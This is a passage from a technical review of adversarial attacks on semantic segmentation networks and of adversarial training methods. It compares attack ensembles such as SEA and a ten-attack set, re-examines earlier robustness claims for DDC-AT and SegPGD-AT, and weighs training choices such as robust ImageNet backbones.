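They compared this schedule with a single 300-step run at a fixed radius and with three 100-step fixed-radius runs from different random starts. On their robust PASCAL VOC UPerNet, the shrinking radius gave the lowest accuracy in almost every combination of loss and radius, and the lowest mIoU in all of them. Its advantage was largest at 12/255. Longer runs and random restarts are the usual remedies in image classification, but both were less effective here. The comparison covers only this network, at 8/255 and 12/255.

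### Choosing the worst result for each image

After the three runs, SEA has three attacked versions of every image and picks one. For pixel accuracy, picking the version of each image with the fewest correct pixels also gives the lowest overall accuracy. For class-wise mIoU, however, the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others.

An invented example with two classes, road and pedestrian, and two 1,000-pixel images shows the difficulty. The first image has 900 road pixels and 100 pedestrian pixels, and the network labels them all correctly. The second has 990 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels. One attack on the second image makes the network label the 10 pedestrian pixels as road, and another makes it label 40 road pixels as pedestrian.

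| Attack on the second image | mIoU within that image | Class-wise mIoU over both images |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian pixels become road | 49.5% | 95.2% |
| Road pixels become pedestrian | 58.0% | 85.6% |

The first attack does more damage within the image, but the second lowers the pooled score far more because the 40 false pedestrian pixels also count against the 100 pedestrian pixels in the other image.

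Three versions of each of 1,449 images give $3^{1449}$ possible selections, too many to check, so Croce and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts by assigning every image the attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole test set. It then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. It repeats this until a full round produces no further decrease, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds. The search needs only the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives for each image, so it adds almost no computation. It can stop at a selection where no single switch lowers the mIoU but several switches together would, so the true worst case among the three attacks may be slightly lower.

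### What each part of SEA contributes

Croce and colleagues also ran the losses separately and in pairs. These are the results for the robust PASCAL VOC UPerNet at 8/255.

| Losses | Accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Masked cross-entropy | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 77.5% | 38.4% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 73.9% | 41.3% |
| Masked and balanced | 73.2% | 35.1% |
| Masked and Jensen-Shannon | 72.2% | 35.2% |
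| Jensen-Shannon and balanced | 73.0% | 34.7% |
| All three (SEA) | 71.7% | 34.6% |

Most of the drop in mIoU comes from choosing between attacks. The masked and Jensen-Shannon losses leave mIoU at 40.6% and 41.3% on their own but at 35.2% together, even though neither targets mIoU. Adding the third loss to the best pair lowers accuracy by another 0.5 points and mIoU by 0.1. The benefit of the ensemble, SEA, also depends on the radius. At 4/255, SEA lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points more than the Jensen-Shannon loss alone, while at 12/255 it lowers accuracy by 3.4 points more than the best single loss.

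To choose the number of steps, they ran SEA on the same network with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 steps per loss. Scores fell substantially up to 300 steps. Increasing the steps to 500 lowered accuracy and mIoU by only about 0.1 points, at both 8/255 and 12/255, so they settled on 300. That difference is no larger than the variation between random starts, since the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.1 to 0.3 points for accuracy and 0.1 to 0.4 for mIoU.

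### Comparison with SegPGD and CosPGD on ADE20K

Croce and colleagues compared SEA with the two earlier segmentation attacks on PASCAL VOC and ADE20K. The table shows their results for two robust ADE20K networks at 8/255. Each individual attack ran for 300 steps, so SEA ran for 900 in total.

| Attack | UPerNet accuracy | UPerNet mIoU | Segmenter accuracy | Segmenter mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 37.6% | 9.9% | 41.7% | 9.7% |
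| SegPGD | 28.5% | 7.4% | 38.5% | 8.6% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 28.5% | 7.2% | 34.2% | 7.7% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 28.5% | 6.6% | 36.2% | 8.5% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 31.1% | 5.3% | 37.8% | 5.6% |
| SEA | 26.4% | 4.9% | 33.3% | 5.4% |

SEA reduces the UPerNet's mIoU to 4.9%, about half the 9.9% that remains under CosPGD. SEA's larger budget explains little of that gap, because the balanced loss alone reduces mIoU to 5.3% in 300 steps. SegPGD lowers the UPerNet's accuracy as much as either of the new losses aimed at accuracy, and SEA's 2.1-point lead on that metric comes entirely from combining attacks.

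Croce and colleagues got their figures for SegPGD and CosPGD from their own implementations, because they had no code from the original groups. They chose the step sizes with a small search at 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated to the other radii. From each run they kept the step with the highest loss, which is not necessarily the one with the most misclassified pixels.

These choices matter most at 12/255, where the step size had not been tuned. SEA's largest reported leads, 17.2 points of accuracy over SegPGD and 28.5 over CosPGD, both come from the PASCAL VOC UPerNet at that radius. When Matyasko and colleagues later ran both attacks with the same optimiser as the new losses, SEA's leads fell to 7.8 and 6.5 points.

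### The ten-attack set of Halmosi and colleagues

In 2024, Halmosi and colleagues built a larger ensemble that runs ten attacks from three groups on every image at a radius of 8/255.

Two are their own and use Projected Adam (PAdam). Adam is an optimiser that developers normally use to train networks. It keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step for each colour value separately, whereas PGD moves every value by the same amount. PAdam applies it to the image for 200 steps with a step size of 2/255, and clips the result to the radius after each step. PAdam-CE raises ordinary cross-entropy. PAdam-Cos lowers the cosine similarity between the network's logits and the reference map. If $u$ stands for all the logits of an image with $d$ pixels, this similarity is

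$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} u_{i,y_i}}{\sqrt{d}\;\|u\|_2}.$$

The numerator sums the logits of the correct classes with equal weight, so apart from the effect of the denominator, a confidently misclassified pixel has no more influence than a correctly classified one. The attack is unrelated to CosPGD, which weights each pixel's cross-entropy by a cosine.

Four attacks come from an earlier version of SEA, and each runs for 300 steps with the shrinking radius. Their losses are masked cross-entropy, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, SegPGD's weighted cross-entropy and a masked spherical loss. The last two were used instead of the balanced masked loss. The spherical loss scales the logits to unit length and then lowers the one for the correct class.

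The last four attacks look for the smallest perturbation that achieves a goal, rather than the most damaging one within a radius. ALMAProx, by Rony and colleagues, tries to make the network mislabel 99% of the pixels. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus penalties that enforce this requirement. PDPGD, by Matyasko and Chau, solves a similar problem with a different optimiser. The other two are versions of Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.003 and at most 200 steps. If one of these attacks returned a perturbation larger than 8/255, Halmosi and colleagues reduced it to that limit. The reduced perturbation may do little damage, because the attack had optimised it at a larger size.

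The table gives their results for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes as image-wise mIoU in percent. The last two columns are for networks trained on fully adversarial batches with three attack steps.

| Attack | Ordinary | DDC-AT | PGD, fully adversarial | SegPGD, fully adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 51.18 | 49.63 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
| PAdam-CE | 1.39 | 1.09 | 20.66 | 23.11 |
| PAdam-Cos | 0.00 | 0.64 | 22.58 | 25.40 |
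| SEA, Jensen-Shannon | 0.67 | 0.74 | 17.15 | 25.14 |
| SEA, masked cross-entropy | 1.51 | 1.03 | 18.13 | 26.23 |
| SEA, masked spherical | 1.53 | 0.73 | 20.95 | 28.41 |
| SEA, SegPGD's loss | 1.73 | 2.81 | 17.74 | 25.48 |
| ALMAProx | 1.87 | 1.35 | 30.86 | 30.53 |
| DAG, step 0.001 | 5.48 | 45.29 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| DAG, step 0.003 | 1.04 | 20.80 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| PDPGD | 1.48 | 11.22 | 32.34 | 31.87 |
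| All ten | 0.00 | 0.02 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

Relying on one attack can be misleading. In the DDC-AT column, DAG with the smaller step size leaves the network with 45.3%, close to its clean score, while PAdam-Cos reduces it to 0.6%. On the two networks trained on fully adversarial batches, the score under DAG is slightly above the clean one. ALMAProx nearly matches the best attacks on the first two networks but barely affects the other two. Halmosi and colleagues found more generally that ALMAProx works best when small perturbations are enough to reach the target.

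PAdam-CE is the strongest single attack on the network trained with SegPGD, two points ahead of the best SEA loss. It uses plain cross-entropy, which the gradient analysis suggests should be the weakest loss, and takes 100 fewer steps. So the optimiser can matter as much as the loss, and the ranking of losses that Croce and colleagues found on their UPerNets and Segmenter does not hold for every network.

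The choice of attack also affects comparisons between networks. SegPGD training seems to be 8.0 points better than PGD training under the Jensen-Shannon attack alone. The difference is 2.5 points under PAdam-CE alone and 6.0 points under all ten attacks.

The ten-attack set is less thorough for class-wise mIoU. It lacks the balanced loss, and Halmosi and colleagues picked the version of each image with the lowest mIoU within that image, even when they were reporting the class-wise score. As in the example with the two street images, this can select the wrong attack. In a small case from their results, a PASCAL VOC PSPNet trained with fully adversarial PGD batches had a class-wise mIoU of 5.34% under one attack alone, but 5.37% in the supposed worst case over all ten. A greedy search like SEA's would have started from 5.34%.

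### Why a flat curve does not prove convergence

If running an attack for longer stops lowering a network's score, this shows only that more steps of the same attack no longer help, though researchers often treat that score as the network's robustness. The score can stop falling for several reasons. With cross-entropy, the loss may keep rising on pixels that are already wrong while no further labels flip. A fixed step size may be too coarse. Gu and colleagues moved each colour value by a third of the radius at every step, and adding more steps of that size doesn't allow a finer adjustment. An optimiser that shortens its steps can instead become too slow to leave a poor region.

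In Gu and colleagues' experiments on PASCAL VOC, changing the attack's loss lowered mIoU more than twice as much as adding 60 steps. Raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 100 lowered the mIoU of the PSPNet trained with three-step PGD from 15.84% to 13.89%, which looks close to the minimum, but SegPGD lowered it to 9.67% with the same 100 steps. Similarly, in the experiments with the shrinking radius, Croce and colleagues got lower scores from 300 steps by changing only where the search began.

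The same doubt applies to the two networks trained with seven attack steps. Their scores fall the least in the Cityscapes table as the attack gets longer, losing only about one point between 40 and 100 steps. But Gu and colleagues did not release the networks trained with SegPGD, and Halmosi and colleagues used three attack steps when they trained their own with the same half-adversarial batches. The scores of about 23% therefore rest on single attacks of 100 steps.

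The accuracy measured with SEA changes by only 0.1 points between 300 and 500 steps, which shows that its three attacks have little to gain from more steps, but a fourth kind of attack might still lower the accuracy. The closest thing to a check is the ten-attack set, which Halmosi and colleagues ran on two UPerNets that Croce and colleagues had released. They found accuracies of 71.8% for the tiny version and 70.6% for the small one, while Croce and colleagues report 71.7% and 71.0% with SEA. The comparison is not exact, because the two groups prepared the images differently, and not fully independent, because their ensembles share two losses. Still, the agreement suggests that SEA's figures for these networks are close to the lowest that attacks of 2024 could reach.

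The step study also covers only PASCAL VOC. Croce and colleagues used 300 steps on ADE20K without testing other numbers there. Gu and colleagues stopped at 100 on Cityscapes, and Halmosi and colleagues ran each of their attacks at one fixed length. Scores for some networks were still falling at 100 steps on Cityscapes, and none of the three groups tested whether they level off by 300.

Adding steps does not solve gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead the attack. AutoAttack, the usual ensemble for image classifiers, includes a black-box attack for this reason. SEA has none, and Croce and colleagues warn that it may overestimate the robustness of networks that mask their gradients. They tested their robust ADE20K Segmenter with perturbations from other networks. At 8/255, perturbations computed on an ordinary Segmenter left it with 68.6% accuracy, and those from a weaker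 adversarially trained one left it with 63.1%. SEA, using the network's own gradients, reduced accuracy to 33.3%. A direct attack is expected to do more damage than borrowed perturbations when the gradients are informative. In the short tests by Xu and colleagues, borrowed perturbations did more damage than the direct attack, which was a warning sign of gradient masking.

### The cost of a reliable test

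Each attack step needs one gradient computation, so counting steps is an easy way to compare how much computation these tests need. ALMAProx uses 500 steps by default. The total for the ten-attack set leaves out PDPGD because Halmosi and colleagues do not give its step count.

| Test | Attacks × steps | Gradient computations per image |
|---|---|---|
| PGD or SegPGD, longest run by Gu and colleagues | 1 × 100 | 100 |
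| One SEA loss | 1 × 300 | 300 |
| SEA | 3 × 300 | 900 |
| Earlier SEA with four losses | 4 × 300 | 1,200 |
| SEA with 500 steps per loss | 3 × 500 | 1,500 |
| Ten-attack set without PDPGD | 2 × 200, 4 × 300, 2 × 200 and 1 × 500 | up to 2,500 |

SEA takes about 1.3 million gradient computations to attack the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC at one radius. Croce and colleagues used about 2.5 million to train their UPerNet on 8,498 images for 50 epochs with five attack steps. Testing the network at one radius therefore takes about half as many gradient computations as training it, and testing at three radii takes more than training.

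If a single attack brings the score close to zero, the network is weak and the developer can skip the remaining attacks. The full ensemble is needed only for networks that still score well after the first attack.

### Tests in papers from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not settled on a common test. *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, the 2025 benchmark, includes a tool that can attack any network in a widely used segmentation library. It offers FGSM, PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD under several kinds of perturbation limit, and it stores earlier results so others need not repeat them. Users set the parameters, so two scores from the tool are comparable only if the attack, radius, step size and number of steps all match. All four are single attacks, and results from SEA and the ten-attack set suggest that a high score under any one of them may still be far above the worst case.

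Some papers rely on older attacks. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) proposes testing networks on transformed images. It compares this method with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, calling them the state of the art for segmentation. That description was already out of date, because SegPGD had outperformed PGD in 2022.

Matyasko and colleagues' comparison of attacks from 2026 comes closer to SEA's standard, with 300 steps and a shrinking radius for every loss.

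## Did the first adversarially trained networks withstand stronger attacks?

They did not. Xu and colleagues released networks trained with DDC-AT and with half-adversarial PGD batches, but these get almost every pixel wrong under the attacks of 2023 and 2024. Networks trained with SegPGD-AT fail in the same way, but the evidence is less direct because Gu and colleagues did not release theirs. The tests used replicas, which were most likely trained with only three attack steps.

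### The first doubts

Xu and colleagues reported 28.7% to 33.8% mIoU for DDC-AT under six steps of BIM, and took their results at 10 and 20 steps as a lower bound on its performance under attack. The first published challenge came in 2022 with SegPGD, by Gu and colleagues, including Hengshuang Zhao, who had also co-written the DDC-AT paper. They reported that 100 attack steps could bring the mIoU of an adversarially trained PSPNet on Cityscapes close to zero. Under 100 steps of PGD, DDC-AT scored 13.0% on Cityscapes and 10.5% on PASCAL VOC, already below the supposed lower bound.

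They concluded that the training attack was too weak. They replaced it with SegPGD but still filled half of every batch with clean images.

### Failure at a quarter of the usual radius

Croce and colleagues attacked the released DDC-AT PSPNet for PASCAL VOC at three radii. The table gives pixel accuracy, then class-wise mIoU, both in percent.

| Attack | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 |
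|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 7.1 and 3.9 | 6.5 and 3.5 | 4.5 and 3.2 |
| SegPGD | 3.9 and 2.2 | 2.6 and 1.6 | 2.1 and 1.3 |
| SEA | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.0 | 0.0 and 0.0 |

Xu and colleagues had trained this network at a radius of 0.03, or 7.65/255. A perturbation of 2/255 is about a quarter of that, so the network should have resisted it easily. Xu and colleagues' simpler half-adversarial network also scored 0.0% on both measures at 4/255, the smallest radius for which Croce and colleagues report its results.

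They write that SegPGD still indicates robustness at 2/255, but an accuracy of 3.9% is already a collapse. Quadrupling the radius gives the adversary far more freedom but lowers mIoU under SegPGD by less than a point, which suggests that the last few correct pixels survived because the attack had stalled. The drop from 10.5% under 100 steps of PGD to 1.3% under 300 steps of SegPGD is also much larger than the remaining drop to zero, so an ensemble was hardly needed to refute this claim.

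### An attack on the backbone's features

Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), at the University of Szeged, reached the same conclusion on a different dataset at about the same time. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, they tested the released Cityscapes PSPNets at a radius of 0.03, using PGD and attacks on the features that the backbone passes to the rest of the network.

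Their basic version, CIRA, draws a random vector $z$ as long as the feature vector $f^b(x)$. It then searches for a perturbation that turns the features towards $z$. In a space with so many dimensions, a random vector is almost certain to point in a very different direction from the original features, so the attack needs no particular target. The hybrid version, CIRA+, adds the usual cross-entropy loss $L$ on the output:

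$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \tfrac{1}{2} L(f(x+\delta), y) + \tfrac{1}{2} \cos\!\left(f^b(x+\delta),\, z\right).$$

Both use Projected Adam, as PAdam does with cross-entropy alone. The table shows mIoU in percent.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 | PAdam, 120 | CIRA, 120 | CIRA+, 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| PGD, half-adversarial | 69.0 | 25.8 | 14.66 | 14.83 | 14.38 | 0.72 |
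| DDC-AT | 71.7 | 28.7 | 14.28 | 12.96 | 10.89 | 0.53 |

The first two columns exactly match Xu and colleagues' published averages, so they probably come from that paper. The other columns are new. Running PGD for 120 steps halves the DDC-AT score, and changing the optimiser or attacking only the features lowers it a little further. The combined loss lowers it to 0.53%, practically the same as the ordinary network's score. Testing with only the other three 120-step attacks would have given DDC-AT a score of about 11%.

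### Did half-adversarial training hide the gradients?

Halmosi and Jelasity suggest that half-adversarial training causes gradient masking, which they call obfuscation, though they describe this hypothesis as speculative. They compared the half-adversarial PGD network with one they had trained on fully adversarial batches. Under 120 steps of PGD, the half-adversarial network scored 14.7% and the fully adversarial one 11.3%. Under CIRA+, the half-adversarial network scored only 0.7%, while the other scored 13.8%. They also ran ALMAProx, with a target of 99% wrong pixels. The attack reached this target against the fully adversarial networks, but failed to reach it on a significant share of images against the half-adversarial ones.

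Later results support only a weak form of it. In the 2024 study, Halmosi and colleagues attacked the same DDC-AT PSPNet with cross-entropy and Adam for 200 steps, and its class-wise mIoU fell below 2%, compared with 13.0% in 2023. (The paper and its supplement attach the attack names to different rows, but the score is below 2% either way.) ALMAProx, which had performed poorly a year earlier, reduced the network's accuracy to 0.95%. These attacks use ordinary gradients through the whole network, so the gradients cannot have been useless.

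The two studies differed in more than the number of steps. In 2023 the group processed images in separate blocks, and in 2024 it attacked whole images at half size, so it is unclear which change made the attacks succeed. The evidence supports only the conclusion that these networks' gradients are a poor guide for attacks with few steps.

### Twelve networks under ten attacks

Halmosi and colleagues then tested twelve half-adversarial networks, one for each combination of the three training methods, two architectures and two datasets. They used their set of ten attacks at a radius of 8/255. The table compares their PSPNet results with the figures first published for each method, all in percentages. The published figures for DDC-AT and PGD training come from a six-step BIM attack. Those for SegPGD-AT are for its three-step version and come from a 100-step PGD attack.

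| Dataset | Training | Published clean mIoU | Published attacked mIoU | Re-tested clean mIoU | mIoU, ten attacks | Image-wise mIoU, ten attacks | Accuracy, ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | DDC-AT | 76.0 | 33.8 | 67.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | PGD | 74.3 | 27.9 | 66.7 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| | SegPGD-AT | 75.4 | 14.5 | 51.6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Cityscapes | DDC-AT | 71.7 | 28.7 | 63.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
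| | PGD | 69.0 | 25.8 | 61.9 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| | SegPGD-AT | 71.0 | 13.0 | 59.7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The six DeepLabv3 networks did no better, and none scored above 0.04% on any measure. The PSPNet trained with PGD on PASCAL VOC was the most robust. No single attack reduced its accuracy below 2.75%, but taking the worst result for each image across the attacks reduced it to 0.51%.

All the scores are so close to zero that the earlier rankings under attack are no longer meaningful. DDC-AT had ranked above the simpler scheme because it better resisted a short BIM attack. It does perform better on clean images, but Xu and colleagues had also claimed that it was more robust to attack.

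The three methods had a small effect on the networks. When Halmosi and colleagues searched for the smallest damaging perturbation, ordinary networks resisted changes up to about 0.25/255, and those trained with DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT resisted changes up to about 0.5/255. This gain disappears in practice because an ordinary image file stores colours in whole levels, so the smallest change it can hold is 1/255. A limit of 0.5/255 is also only about a fifteenth of the radius used in training.

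### Could the test procedure explain the collapse?

The re-tested clean scores are 7 to 9 points below the published ones even for the networks Xu and colleagues released, so the procedures clearly differed. Halmosi and colleagues say that some details appear only in the code.

| | Image preparation | Attack and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Xu et al., Gu et al. | Overlapping tiles | Each tile attacked separately, predictions averaged where tiles overlap; clean images also averaged with their mirror image |
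| Croce et al. (PASCAL VOC) | Resized to 512 × 512, central 473 × 473 crop | Crop attacked once |
| Halmosi et al. | PASCAL VOC scaled to 512 pixels on one side, Cityscapes to 1024 × 512 | Whole image attacked once, no averaging |

(The main text of the 2024 paper gives 512 pixels as the longer side of a PASCAL VOC image, and the supplement gives it as the shorter side.)

Mirroring raised the clean scores but not the scores under attack. With tiling, if each tile gets its own perturbation, a pixel where two tiles overlap can be altered in two different ways, so no single image that an adversary could submit corresponds to the final map.

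These differences are far too small to explain the collapse. Halmosi and colleagues report that they could reproduce the published values with the original procedure, but they do not print the reproduced figures. Switching procedures lowers a released network's score on clean images by 7 to 9 points, while its score under attack falls by 26 to 34 points, to zero. The networks might still be unusually fragile on images larger than their training crops, but that does not explain the collapse on PASCAL VOC, where Croce and colleagues also measured zero when they attacked crops of 473 by 473 pixels, the usual training size for these PSPNets.

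Two groups tested the released networks from DDC-AT and half-adversarial PGD training with different attacks and different image preparation, and both measured scores near zero. This is about as firm a refutation of the networks' robustness as this kind of evidence can provide.

### What remains open about SegPGD-AT

Halmosi and colleagues write that the published networks of both groups show no sign of robustness. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports for SegPGD-AT, because they tested only replicas they trained with the original code.

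The number of attack steps matters because Gu and colleagues published results for both three and seven. The supplement gives the batch size (16), the initial learning rate (0.01) and the length of training (50 epochs on PASCAL VOC and 400 on Cityscapes), but not the number of attack steps. However, the paper states that the configurations were identical to those of the PGD networks, which used three steps. The number was therefore probably three, so the seven-step networks, the strongest in the SegPGD paper, were probably not tested, even as replicas.

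Croce and colleagues did not test these networks either. In their comparison of robust networks, they copied the published 17.0% for the PSPNet trained on PASCAL VOC with seven-step attacks, and warned that testing with 100 steps of SegPGD may overestimate its robustness.

The replicas also differ from the originals on clean images. On PASCAL VOC, the PSPNet replica scores 51.6% mIoU, almost 24 points below the published figure. Judging by the released networks, the change of procedure accounts for about 8 of those points, which leaves about 16 unexplained. On Cityscapes, only about 4 points are unexplained. The PASCAL VOC replica labels 67% of the foreground pixels correctly on clean images, compared with 87% for the DDC-AT network, so its training must have differed in some way from the original. Halmosi and colleagues describe its clean performance as only slightly worse than normal and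 do not discuss the gap. The Cityscapes replicas are therefore better evidence about SegPGD-AT.

There is still little reason to expect that the original three-step networks would withstand stronger attacks. Under 100 steps of PGD on Cityscapes, the original network and DDC-AT both scored 13.0%, and DDC-AT then fell to 0.01% under the ten attacks. The seven-step networks are harder to predict. They scored about 23% in the same test, and their scores fell little as the attack grew longer. But the half-adversarial PGD network in the 2023 study also scored over 14% under three 120-step attacks before CIRA+ reduced it to 0.7%, so a stable score under PGD is weak evidence of robustness. Training with more attack steps could in principle compensate for leaving half of each batch clean, but the available results do not show whether it does.

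The same limit applies to the broader conclusion that half-adversarial batches produce no robustness at all. Halmosi and colleagues support it with a good comparison, since networks trained the same way but on fully adversarial batches had some robustness. Yet all twelve half-adversarial networks have a ResNet-50 backbone, and those with a known step count were trained with three steps. The group tested only two proportions of adversarial examples, half and all, and says it lacked the resources to study others.

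### Old baselines in a paper of 2026

In their 2026 paper on EroSeg-AT, Song and colleagues still present DDC-AT and SegPGD as methods that improve robustness, and they use SegPGD-AT as a baseline. They cite neither Croce and colleagues nor Halmosi and colleagues.

Their own results for undefended networks show that their tests are weak. On PASCAL VOC, an undefended PSPNet keeps 13.4% mIoU under their Carlini-Wagner attack and 6.2% under 20 steps of PGD. Under the ten attacks of the 2024 study, an undefended PSPNet scores 0.00% on the same dataset. In the 20-step PGD test, three-step SegPGD-AT reaches 15.0% and three-step EroSeg-AT reaches 18.5%, which are 8.8 and 12.3 points above the undefended network.

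## Which training choices produce networks that keep accuracy under attack?

Half-adversarial training left networks with almost no correct pixels under strong attacks, but other training schemes work much better against the same attacks. The most successful one starts from a backbone that already resists attacks on ImageNet, then attacks every training image with five steps. At an attack radius of 8/255, the resulting network still labels about 71% of pixels correctly on PASCAL VOC, with an mIoU of about 35%. On ADE20K, the same scheme gives an mIoU of only about 5% at that radius.

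Networks that keep accuracy under attack differ from those that lose it in the share of training images that are attacked, the number of attack steps, the length of training, the starting weights and the architecture. Many published comparisons change several of these at once, so they cannot show which one made the difference.

### Attacking every image instead of half

To isolate the effect of the share of attacked images, Halmosi and colleagues trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on fully adversarial batches and kept the other settings of the half-adversarial networks, including the ordinary ResNet-50 backbone and the number of epochs. The table gives their PSPNet results as accuracy / class-wise mIoU, in percent. The scores under attack come from their set of ten attacks at 8/255.

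| Dataset | Training attack | Share of images attacked | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | None | 0 | 93.09 / 66.28 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| | PGD | Half | 92.52 / 61.85 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
| | PGD | All | 83.83 / 32.74 | 51.45 / 16.37 |
| | SegPGD | Half | 91.77 / 59.71 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| | SegPGD | All | 83.32 / 31.19 | 69.84 / 20.29 |
| PASCAL VOC | None | 0 | 91.85 / 68.87 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
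| | PGD | Half | 91.23 / 66.73 | 0.51 / 0.06 |
| | PGD | All | 79.26 / 24.31 | 39.25 / 5.37 |
| | SegPGD | Half | 88.19 / 51.59 | 0.19 / 0.02 |
| | SegPGD | All | 79.12 / 23.27 | 46.15 / 5.88 |

The SegPGD rows give the cleanest comparison because the same group trained both versions with the same code, whereas Xu and colleagues had trained the half-adversarial PGD networks. On Cityscapes, attacking all the training images instead of half raised robust mIoU from 0.01% to 20.29% but cut clean mIoU from 59.71% to 31.19%.

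On PASCAL VOC, accuracy makes the gain look much larger than it is. Labelling every pixel "background" gives 74% accuracy. Under attack, the fully adversarial PSPNets score well below that, and their mIoU is only about two points higher than that of the all-background labelling.

In their supplement, Halmosi and colleagues call the share of attacked images the most decisive factor, which fits these results. However, with the same number of epochs, a fully adversarial network trains on no clean images and also on twice as many attacked ones as a half-adversarial network. They did not train a half-adversarial network for twice as long, which would show whether the clean images do harm or the attacked ones are too few.

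### Why attacking every image is not enough

Croce and colleagues attacked every image in all their adversarial training runs, so their results show how much the other choices matter.

Adversarial training that starts from an ordinary backbone can fail to make a network robust. A UPerNet trained this way on PASCAL VOC, for 50 epochs with two attack steps, had a clean mIoU of 77.4%, compared with 77.2% for a UPerNet trained only on clean images. The ensemble attack SEA reduced the adversarially trained network's mIoU to 0.1% at 4/255, the radius used in training. On ADE20K, 128 epochs of the same training gave 0.0% mIoU under attack and a clean mIoU nearly five points lower than ordinary training did.

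Croce and colleagues point out that two-step adversarial training for 50 epochs on ImageNet is enough to make image classifiers robust. They suspect that segmentation needs more because the attack is harder to carry out. They did not report how the failed networks scored under the two-step attack used in training, so it is unclear whether the networks never learned to resist that attack or learned to resist only that attack.

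On PASCAL VOC, a network trained with two attack steps for 50 epochs had an mIoU of 0.1% under attacks of radius 4/255. Using five steps raised this to 59.0%, and keeping two steps but training for 300 epochs raised it to 59.6%. At radius 8/255, the five-step network did much better than the 300-epoch network, scoring 28.2% compared with 16.6%, and it took only a third as much computation to train.

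### Starting from a robust backbone

The third remedy, and the main proposal of Croce and colleagues, is to change the starting weights. The classifiers usually used as backbones are trained only on clean ImageNet images and have no resistance to attack. Their ordinary ConvNeXt-T classifier labels 80.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but none when an attack can change each colour value by up to 4/255. An adversarially trained version labels 72.7% correctly on clean images and 49.5% under attack.

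Their method, PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Models adversarial training), works as follows:

1. Download an ImageNet classifier that somebody has already trained to resist attacks within a radius.
2. Use its weights as the starting point for the backbone.
3. Start the decoder from random weights, as in ordinary training.
4. Train the whole network on segmentation, attacking every image.

PIR-AT and training from an ordinary backbone use the same loss, attack and network, and differ only in initialisation. The table shows the class-wise mIoU under SEA for UPerNet trained each way on PASCAL VOC. The cost column counts gradient computations per training image over the whole of training.

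| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 4.7 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 | 5.1 |

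With two attack steps and 50 epochs of training, the network becomes robust only if it starts from the robust backbone. Its mIoU under perturbations of 4/255 is then 60.8%, compared with 0.1% from the ordinary backbone. With five steps, the robust backbone adds about six points at both 4/255 and 8/255.

Starting from a robust backbone seems to make a network about as robust as long training from an ordinary one, but in fewer epochs. With five steps, 50 epochs from the robust backbone and 300 from the ordinary one give scores within half a point of each other at every radius. Combining a robust backbone with long training might do better still. Croce and colleagues show example images from a PIR-AT network trained for 300 epochs, which they call their most robust, but they do not include its scores in this comparison.

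They also do not test why the starting weights matter so much. This may be because a robust backbone already produces features that change little under attack, so the decoder can learn from them even when the training attack is weak. Measuring how robust the backbone remains after segmentation training, or training the decoder with the backbone frozen, would help check this. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

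### The computation behind two schedules

With $k$ attack steps per image, training on $N$ images for $E$ epochs takes

$$C = N \cdot E \cdot (k+1)$$

gradient computations. On the 8,498 PASCAL VOC training images of Croce and colleagues, two-step PIR-AT for 50 epochs takes $8{,}498 \times 50 \times 3$, or about 1.3 million. Two-step training from an ordinary backbone for 300 epochs takes $8{,}498 \times 300 \times 3$, or about 7.6 million, and gives slightly lower mIoU at all three radii. This is the sixfold saving that they report. For comparison, 50 epochs of ordinary training without attacks take about 0.4 million.

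The true saving may be less than sixfold, because the ordinary backbone was tested only at 50 and 300 epochs. Its two-step mIoU at 4/255 rises from 0.1% to 59.6% between those points, and it may reach the higher figure well before epoch 300.

Five-step PIR-AT for 50 epochs takes about 2.5 million gradient computations, a third as many as the two-step, 300-epoch schedule, and its mIoU at 8/255 is twice as high (34.6% against 16.6%). A developer with more compute than the smallest schedule needs should therefore add attack steps before adding epochs.

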